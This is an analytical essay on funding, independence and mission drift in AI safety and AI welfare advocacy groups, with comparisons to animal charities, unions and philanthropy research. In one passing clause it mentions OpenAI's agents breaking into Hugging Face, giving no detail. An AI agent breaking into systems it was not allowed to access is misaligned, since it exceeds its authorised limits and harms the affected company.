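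If the withdrawn remark reflected part of the donor's thinking, public attitudes affected AI welfare research through him: the researchers did not need to please voters, but their potential funder did not want to risk his credibility on a subject that sounded odd. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the subject would damage anyone's reputation. He thought that a community that ignored whether the minds it aims to control have moral value had lost its way. He had a stake in the dispute, since Good Ventures' changes also seemed to rule out grants to his organisation. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had been about causes Good Ventures was keeping.

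Other donors partly filled the gap. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, launched a Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). The Navigation Fund later passed this work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb funds both, so the transfer did not add a new source of money.

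Macroscopic Ventures has also funded Eleos, the NYU centre and Rethink Priorities, according to the listings site Granted AI. After the consortium's first round, Longview asked for about $2.5 million to support projects it had vetted but could not fund, according to a notice that Granted AI copied. Coefficient Giving committed about 140 times that amount to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider grants for work on digital minds again, but the announcement gave no reason. By then Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on AI welfare, and its 123-page document describing the Claude 4 models spent 22 pages on whether the models might matter morally. Good Ventures may have changed its position simply because the subject no longer seemed eccentric.

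The new donors also have preferences. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), Longview Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, and preferred rigorous, open-minded work to "advocacy for a particular viewpoint". It also wanted applicants to understand how digital minds bear on catastrophic risks from AI. SAPAN could perhaps meet these terms, but UFAIR almost certainly could not. This channelling is easy to defend while nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, and it will make the cautious part of the field grow faster than the part that seeks popular support.

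Longview's interests have changed within a year. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) describes a new interest in how religious communities will approach digital minds, and a stronger interest than before in how society should respond to AI systems that seem to have moral status. A scholar who takes up religion and AI next year could be responding to Longview or to the Pope's 2026 encyclical on AI. Longview asks applicants on its form what they would do without the grant. Their answers would show how much its money changes people's plans, but they are private.

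### Access to the companies' models

Eleos and Anthropic have been close from the start. Eleos's 2024 filing lists Kyle Fish as president and Long as vice-president, and Fish left for Anthropic that autumn. In July 2025, NYU advertised an event at which Fish and Eleos staff would discuss Claude 4's welfare assessments (NYU, 2025). Eleos also evaluated Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to Eleos AI Research's job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

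Eleos takes no corporate donations, according to *Eleos AI Research*, a profile on the job site Simplify. But it needs Anthropic to give it access to unreleased models, and Anthropic can end that access at any time because no law requires anyone to assess a model's welfare. Eleos therefore has a reason to be tactful about an awkward finding. It also has some bargaining power, because Anthropic would struggle to find another assessor with the same experience and would look bad if it dropped a critic. There is no evidence that Eleos has ever softened a result.

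An organisation's recommendations may be easier to influence than its findings. Eleos looks for measures that also serve other goals, especially AI safety. It argues that these are worth taking even if AI systems turn out to have no interests, which is a good reason to favour them given the uncertainty. But they are also the measures a company will find easiest to accept. Letting a model end a distressing conversation costs little, whereas withdrawing a profitable product because it might be suffering would be very expensive. Eleos would show its independence most clearly by recommending a measure that expensive if its evidence ever supported it.

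Long knows about this problem. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people were especially bad at caring about other minds when there was "a lot of money to be made by not caring". The field is so small that well-informed outsiders are hard to find. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, disclosed a conflict of interest, and Eleos's 2024 filing lists her as a board member.

The companies also employ more of the people who work on the subject. Longview offers to help people get jobs at AI companies, and Google DeepMind has hired for this work. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* that two DeepMind researchers, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel, argue that continuing public debate could produce agreement on how to treat AI systems even if people never settle whether they are conscious. A young researcher who hopes for such a job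 has a mild incentive not to offend likely employers.

### Do lovable chatbots crowd out other AI systems?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped letting ChatGPT users choose GPT-4o. So many people protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and people protested again. No AI welfare organisation has mobilised supporters on this scale.

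Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o and found two main kinds of complaint. Some people had built the model into their work, and others felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI had given them no choice, which helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights, though these seem to have been mainly the users' own rights.

Users' interests could conflict with a model's, if it has any. Someone who loves a chatbot wants it to stay available, affectionate and unchanged. A model that could suffer might be better off if it refused some conversations or was redesigned in ways its admirers would hate. Many of the protesters were campaigning to keep a product, which makes them what McCarthy and Zald call beneficiary constituents, supporters who stand to gain if the campaign succeeds. An AI welfare group that recruited them as conscience constituents,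 who support a cause without standing to gain from it, might lose them as soon as it proposed changing the chatbot.

Experiments give some idea of which AI systems attract sympathy. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm AI systems with various features. A human-like body and sociable behaviour, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, raised moral concern most. These features are poor evidence of feeling, because a company can add them to a product on purpose. A program that sorts insurance claims would have none of them even if it could feel.

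Most people do not yet think chatbots feel much. A study by Ladak and colleagues, which Pauketat summarises, compared 14 AI systems with 12 other entities, and its 975 participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But in the Sentience Institute's national survey, about one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some AI system was already sentient, and concern for AI welfare had risen since 2021. Both results can be right, since a minority of believers has little effect on an average. That minority would still be large enough to supply a campaign group with members.

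None of this shows that affection for companion chatbots reduces concern for other AI systems. Testing that would take an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's on extinction headlines. Researchers could show some participants a story about a beloved chatbot, then ask all participants about the treatment of the program that sorts claims. Affection for chatbots might instead increase concern for other systems, as keeping a dog sometimes leads people to worry about pigs.

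It is also unclear whether the lovable chatbot and the faceless program are separate beings, because the same model may comfort a lonely person and process a company's invoices. Longview Philanthropy lists as an open question whether an AI system's identity lies in the character it plays, the model or the hardware. If identity lies in the model, protecting a popular chatbot could also protect the invoice program, but it would not if identity lies in the character.

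Of the five organisations described here, only UFAIR clearly owes its existence to attachment to AI. The Sentience Institute has surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, but it has also studied AI systems that people don't confide in. Longview, the main funder, is wary of attachment. It warns against "overzealous sympathy" that could block measures to reduce AI's risks, and also against refusing to accept evidence about models' internal states.

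### Pets, hens and fish

Animal charities have long had a clearer version of this problem. In the mid-2010s, Animal Charity Evaluators, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, estimated how donations to US animal charities were divided. The table compares its estimates with rough numbers of animals from the same period.

| | Share of donations | Animals in the US each year |
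|---|---|---|
| Pet shelters | About 66% | About 6.5 million dogs and cats entering shelters |
| Groups working only on farmed animals | About 1% | About 9 billion land animals slaughtered |

On these figures, shelters received tens of thousands of times as much per animal. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the remaining third went to groups with mixed programmes, some of which also helped farmed animals. Counting animals also doesn't measure how much good an extra dollar would do. But the gap is too wide for these corrections to close. Appeal counted for more than need here, as it did among the animals at the Paris zoo. People live with dogs and name them, while few ever meet a hen, and helping hens may mean paying more for eggs.

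Fish do even worse. By one widely used estimate, farms killed between 78 billion and 171 billion of them worldwide in 2019, compared with roughly 80 billion land animals. Estimates for farmed insects go up to about a trillion a year. The US law on humane slaughter covers neither fish nor poultry, and for a long time hardly any charities worked on fish or insects.

Charity evaluators and a few rich donors partly corrected for this. Animal Charity Evaluators judged groups on how much suffering they could prevent per dollar, and most of its top recommendations worked on farmed animals. In early 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began making large grants to groups that pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2024 it gave one of these groups, Mercy For Animals, $12.38 million for corporate campaigns. The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from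 less than 10% to about 40% in less than ten years.

The money mostly went to groups that already worked on farmed animals, rather than turning pet charities into farmed-animal charities. One of them, The Humane League, had started in 2005 as Hugs for Puppies but was campaigning for hens well before the grants arrived. McDonald's had also promised to give up eggs from caged hens in 2015, the year before the grants. The grants were therefore a case of channelling, and they moved the field towards farmed animals, which are more numerous than pets, while most of the public kept giving to shelters.

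This kind of correction depends on what the donor is willing to believe. The areas Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 included farmed invertebrates and wild animals, which had the fewest other supporters. Moskovitz wrote that he had long considered funding insect welfare instead of helping chickens, cows or pigs, but was not yet convinced. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

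Some of the people who made the case for farmed animals now work on AI welfare, including two of the NYU centre's staff who used to work for Animal Charity Evaluators. Correcting for popularity will be harder with AI than with farmed animals, because an evaluator could count hens and point to good evidence that they feel pain, whereas nobody knows whether to count AI models, copies or conversations, or whether any of them can suffer. A donor who wanted to help the AI systems that the public overlooks would have no reliable way to tell which of them, if any, needed help.

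## How can drift be told from strategy, and what limits it?

It is easier to check whether an organisation is doing what it set out to do than whether its cause deserves the money. A board member can read the organisation's minutes and accounts, and a donor can ask to see them. An outside researcher usually has only public statements, tax filings and whatever legislators' staff are willing to reveal.

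### Questions about a popular campaign

If a group that worries about loss of control starts a campaign on children and chatbots, the most useful evidence that this is strategy rather than drift would be a dated plan explaining how the campaign will serve the original aim. The group might predict that it will win a law requiring outside auditors to test new models, and that the same auditors could later test for loss of control. The board could check that prediction two years later, whereas almost any campaign would fulfil a promise to "build a broader movement". An honest group may have no plan because it had to react quickly, as some did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it can still write down its reasons at the time.

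The board could then ask whether its demands would still serve the organisation's main goal if legislators settled the popular issue tomorrow. If every state banned companion chatbots for teenagers, giving auditors access to unreleased models would still help to prevent loss of control of AI, but stricter age checks would not. Similarly, if a company found a way to cool its data centre without water, a campaigner who feared advanced AI would still oppose the data centre. Sometimes the popular issue really is settled. Greenpeace kept pressing for a wider ban on dumping after Shell gave up sinking the Brent Spar oil storage buoy, which is good evidence that its concern went beyond that case.

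The earlier two-issue example depended on whether money raised on one issue could be spent on the other. Financial statements seldom show this, because most donations go into the same bank account. A board can get a better idea from the share of income that donors have earmarked and the hours staff spend on each issue. It could also check how many people who joined because of chatbots later respond to an appeal about loss of control.

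Another test is whether the group would accept a deal that met its original aim but did nothing about the popular issue. The Trahan draft came close to such a deal, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against it were hard to interpret, because a group can have a good reason to refuse, such as keeping allies it will need for the next bill. Accepting the opposite deal would be more revealing. If a group gave up its demand for tests of dangerous models in return for a law on children's chatbots, it would have traded its aim for something that was supposed to serve that aim. It is easy to give the right answer to a hypothetical question, so before negotiations begin, the board should write down the least it would accept.

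### A worked audit

Two American sociologists, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman, measured a similar change in local trade unions. In *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, Voss (2013) explains that they compared how many staff were organising workers with how many were looking after existing contracts, and examined each union's training and tactics. An auditor could measure a campaign group's message, demands and spending in a similar way.

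Two invented groups, Alder and Birch, each say that loss of control makes up 60% of their priorities. An auditor classifies each group's public statements over a year, its demands, and its budget, including staff time.

| Share devoted to loss of control | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priority | 60% | 60% |
| Messages | 10% | 10% |
| Demands | 55% | 15% |
| Spending | 50% | 20% |

Someone who saw only their advertisements could not tell Alder and Birch apart. Alder's demands and spending are both within 10 percentage points of its stated priority, so it seems to be framing its case in popular terms while still working on loss of control. Birch's demands are 45 points below its stated priority, and its spending is 40 points below. Birch has probably drifted, unless it can explain the gap.

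The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much money reaches the original aim. If each group raises and spends $2 million a year, and donations are proportional to messages, appeals about loss of control bring in $200,000 for each group. Alder spends $1 million on loss of control and Birch spends $400,000, so at least $800,000 of Alder's spending on it and $200,000 of Birch's must come from appeals about other issues. But donations may be unrelated to messages. If one foundation paid for all of Alder's work on loss of control, the popular appeals might be contributing nothing to it.

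Alder could be worse than its stated demands and spending labels suggest. Even if 11 of its 20 demands concern loss of control, its lobbyists might drop those 11 whenever a legislator objects. Alder also labels its own spending, so it could relabel an ordinary conference as easily as some scientists relabelled their grants as Alzheimer's research. The auditor should therefore check some timesheets and ask legislators' staff what Alder's lobbyists actually pressed for.

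Birch could be better than it looks. If it also has 20 demands, only three concern loss of control, but another six might give inspectors general powers to test AI models. Those powers could also be used against loss of control, and counting these six demands would raise the share of Birch's demands that address it from 15% to 45%. Birch might also be in the second year of a five-year plan to build up its income, or it might have left most work on loss of control to an ally that does it better.

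The stated priority of 60% is ambiguous too. Birch may mean that loss of control accounts for 60% of the harm it fears, even if it thinks it can do little about that risk this year. It would be fairer to ask each group in advance how it plans to divide its spending, then track the figures for several years. A share that rises from 20% to 30% and then 40% would fit a plan to raise money first, but a fall from 50% to 20% would need a different explanation.

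### Large grants without conditions

Of the possible remedies, large unrestricted grants have the best evidence, although most of it comes from the recipients. By early 2025 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations without restricting how or when they spent it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American research organisation, surveyed recipients three times.

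*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the final survey. Of the leaders invited, 813 (43%) completed it. About 30% of respondents described their organisation as an advocacy group. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Most recipients planned to spread the money over at least two years.

After receiving the gift, 29% of organisations began looking for funding that fitted their values and strategy better, and 10% turned down at least one grant because it did not fit. This is the most relevant result, since a group that can afford to refuse a grant is harder to capture. But CEP didn't ask similar organisations without a Scott gift the same question, and some of them presumably refuse grants too. Its comparison of the two kinds of organisation used tax filings, which only cover finances.

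The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme offers five years of flexible support and money to strengthen the organisation itself. Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, surveyed the programme's 289 early grantees and received 110 usable replies. Grantees said the money helped them keep to their core purpose, and 85% said they had become more financially resilient. The evaluation defined resilience partly as not having to carry out the priorities of funders, governments or the public, which is close to the freedom a campaign group needs.

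Funding ties give some reason to discount both studies a little. Ford commissioned the BUILD evaluation, and some grantees were still waiting to hear whether they would get more money. CEP had accepted $10 million from Scott, although it paid for its study with money from other donors, including Ford. The two main studies of flexible funding therefore share a funder that believes in it.

Flexible money protects a group from its funders' preferences but not from its leaders' enthusiasms. Fortune (2022) reported that 98% of recipients in the first CEP survey were using the gift to improve existing programmes and start new ones. FUNDAR, a Mexican organisation that promotes democracy, used its BUILD grant to support the parents of 43 students who disappeared in 2014, though it had never worked in that area. FUNDAR thought this served its mission and may well have been right, but a leader with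 worse judgement would have had the same freedom.

Growth creates another pressure. Two years after a Scott gift, the median recipient's expenses had risen by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar organisations. Its fundraising costs had risen by 40%, while those of similar organisations had hardly changed. About 28% of leaders expected at least some difficulty paying for what the gift had started. Among the BUILD grantees, 30% said the grant had paid for growth they could not sustain, and 19% said they had become more dependent on Ford. The share whose planning suffered because they did not know whether Ford would fund them again rose from 25% in 2021 to 38% in 2024.

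These problems have not been as bad as many foundations feared. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023) describes few harmful effects in the second CEP survey, and in the third, only 2% of leaders had faced a major challenge. Still, an AI safety group that doubles its staff with a three-year grant will have twice as many salaries to fund in the fourth year, when it may be very tempted to take up a popular issue. Saving part of the money would be safer. The median Scott recipient had about twice as many months of reserves as similar organisations two years later.

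### More sources of income

Research gives mixed support to the advice, often given to board members, that a nonprofit should have as many sources of income as possible. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined decades of studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which they discuss in Nonprofit Quarterly. Having more kinds of income sometimes improved a nonprofit's financial health, sometimes made no difference and sometimes harmed it. The studies also measured financial health in different ways, from revenue growth to survival.

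None of those outcomes is the same as keeping to a mission. Hung and Hager think a group with several sources of income may be freer because it does not depend on one funder, but they leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one. Each new source also takes staff time and expertise, and can discourage other donors. Their example is a museum visitor who buys a book that earns the museum $15, decides this is enough support, and ignores an appeal that would have brought in $150.

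The effect also depends on which kind of income replaces which. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (2014) found that replacing earned income with donations made a nonprofit's income steadier but lower, while replacing investment income with donations made it steadier and higher.

An AI safety group can have many donors and still depend on the AI industry. Ten employees of AI companies all depend on similar share prices, so a group that relied on them would be little safer than one with a single rich donor. Thousands of small donors would be more independent of the industry, but a group that needs them may face pressure from public opinion instead of from a funder.

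### Giving members a vote

Internal democracy could stop leaders from putting their own jobs ahead of the cause, as Michels feared they would. The best-known exception to his iron law is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union in which two parties competed for office, so each had good reason to expose the other's failings.

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in *Union Democracy* (1956). Lipset (1988) recalls that they sampled workshops as well as individuals, to compare similar men in different surroundings. The differences were large and consistent, even with a basic sample of 434 men.

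The union's democracy is hard to copy. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, the book attributes it to a combination of the union's history and laws, printers' status and culture, and many other factors. Lipset and colleagues mostly compared these factors two at a time, so they could not work out how much each one mattered. Introducing elections will not by itself give a campaign group two established parties. The study also concerned whether members could control their leaders, and members who have that control may still depart from the original aim.

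In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) looked more directly at changes in goals and tactics. They studied 14 local unions in northern California and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. Most of the unions concentrated on serving existing members and found it hard to change. Members liked the services they were used to, and staff worried about losing power or their jobs. But about a third of the unions did change, and put much more effort into organising workers.

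In all the unions that changed, a crisis had brought in new leaders, some staff had experience in other social movements, and the parent union supported the change. Sometimes the parent union took control of the local union and installed the new leaders. Outside intervention can therefore restore an organisation's purpose as well as divert it. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) gives democracy a larger role in reform, but it relies partly on its authors' own experience.

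Voting can also make drift official. If an AI safety group has 1,000 members and recruits another 4,000 through a campaign against data centres, the newcomers will have 80% of the votes. They could replace the group's aim even if its rules required a two-thirds majority. The Sierra Club faced a similar danger in its 2004 election. A waiting period before new members can vote would make a sudden takeover harder, but it would not stop a gradual change in what members want.

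### Disclosure and outside evaluation

Donor disclosure helps outsiders notice a possible conflict of interest. Some child-safety groups left OpenAI's coalition once they knew who was paying for it. But donors' names and gift sizes may not be enough, because they would not have revealed David Gelbaum's threat to the Sierra Club or the condition on Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. Groups should therefore publish any conditions along with the donors' names, though a donor can still make a threat in private.

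The evidence for disclosure comes mostly from cases like these, which show that it can change how other people treat a group, but not that it keeps the group's agenda from drifting. Disclosure may also frighten away people who support an unpopular cause. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names had become public had faced threats and lost their jobs. An AI welfare group might lose a donor who fears ridicule, and then depend more on the donors who remain. Publishing only large gifts would reduce this problem, and little would be lost by leaving out small donors, who have little power to change an agenda.

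McCarthy and Zald described how donors rarely see the results of what they pay for, a problem that independent evaluation addresses. Charity evaluators have had some success in animal welfare, where they directed money towards farmed animals. But many organisations collect little evidence that evaluators could use. In the final CEP survey, 32% of leaders said they were collecting no information about the Scott gift's effect on the people they served. The most common measure, used by 44%, was the number of people served. Only 21% monitored political outcomes, and 2% ran a randomised trial.

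Evaluation can pull a group towards whatever is easiest to count. An AI safety group can report how many people signed a petition about chatbots, but it cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented. A funder can also have a lot of control over its evaluator. Ford ended the BUILD evaluation early, after the first phase of data collection, though it gave sensible reasons, including the clarity of the findings and a coming change of leadership. An evaluator would be more independent if several funders paid in advance for a fixed number of reports.

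An AI safety group could also ask for a more modest evaluation, such as the audit of Alder and Birch. The evaluator would only have to judge whether the group's work matched what it had promised, not whether extinction matters more than unemployment.

### Planning to close

An organisation that has agreed to close has less reason to look for a new problem to keep itself going. Freedom to Marry, an American group that campaigned for same-sex marriage, closed within a year of the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalised it nationwide. But the March of Dimes did useful work after the polio vaccine, so closing is not always better for the public.

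Planned closure creates its own pressures. Staff may leave early to find other jobs, and the remaining leaders may hurry to spend money or settle for a weak law they can announce before closing. They may also favour their allies, as the Garland Fund's directors did when its money ran down. A campaign group that closes when public interest is low also loses the contacts and experience it would need when interest returns.

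AI safety groups have no clear point at which to close, because no court ruling or vaccine is likely to end the risk of losing control of AI. They could close after winning a particular law, but the next generation of models might make that law inadequate. It is more practical for a group to set a date on which it will close unless its board votes to continue, after reading an outside report on whether its work still serves its original aim. Most boards would prefer to carry on, so the group could require a two-thirds vote to continue and bar anyone whose salary depends on the result from voting.
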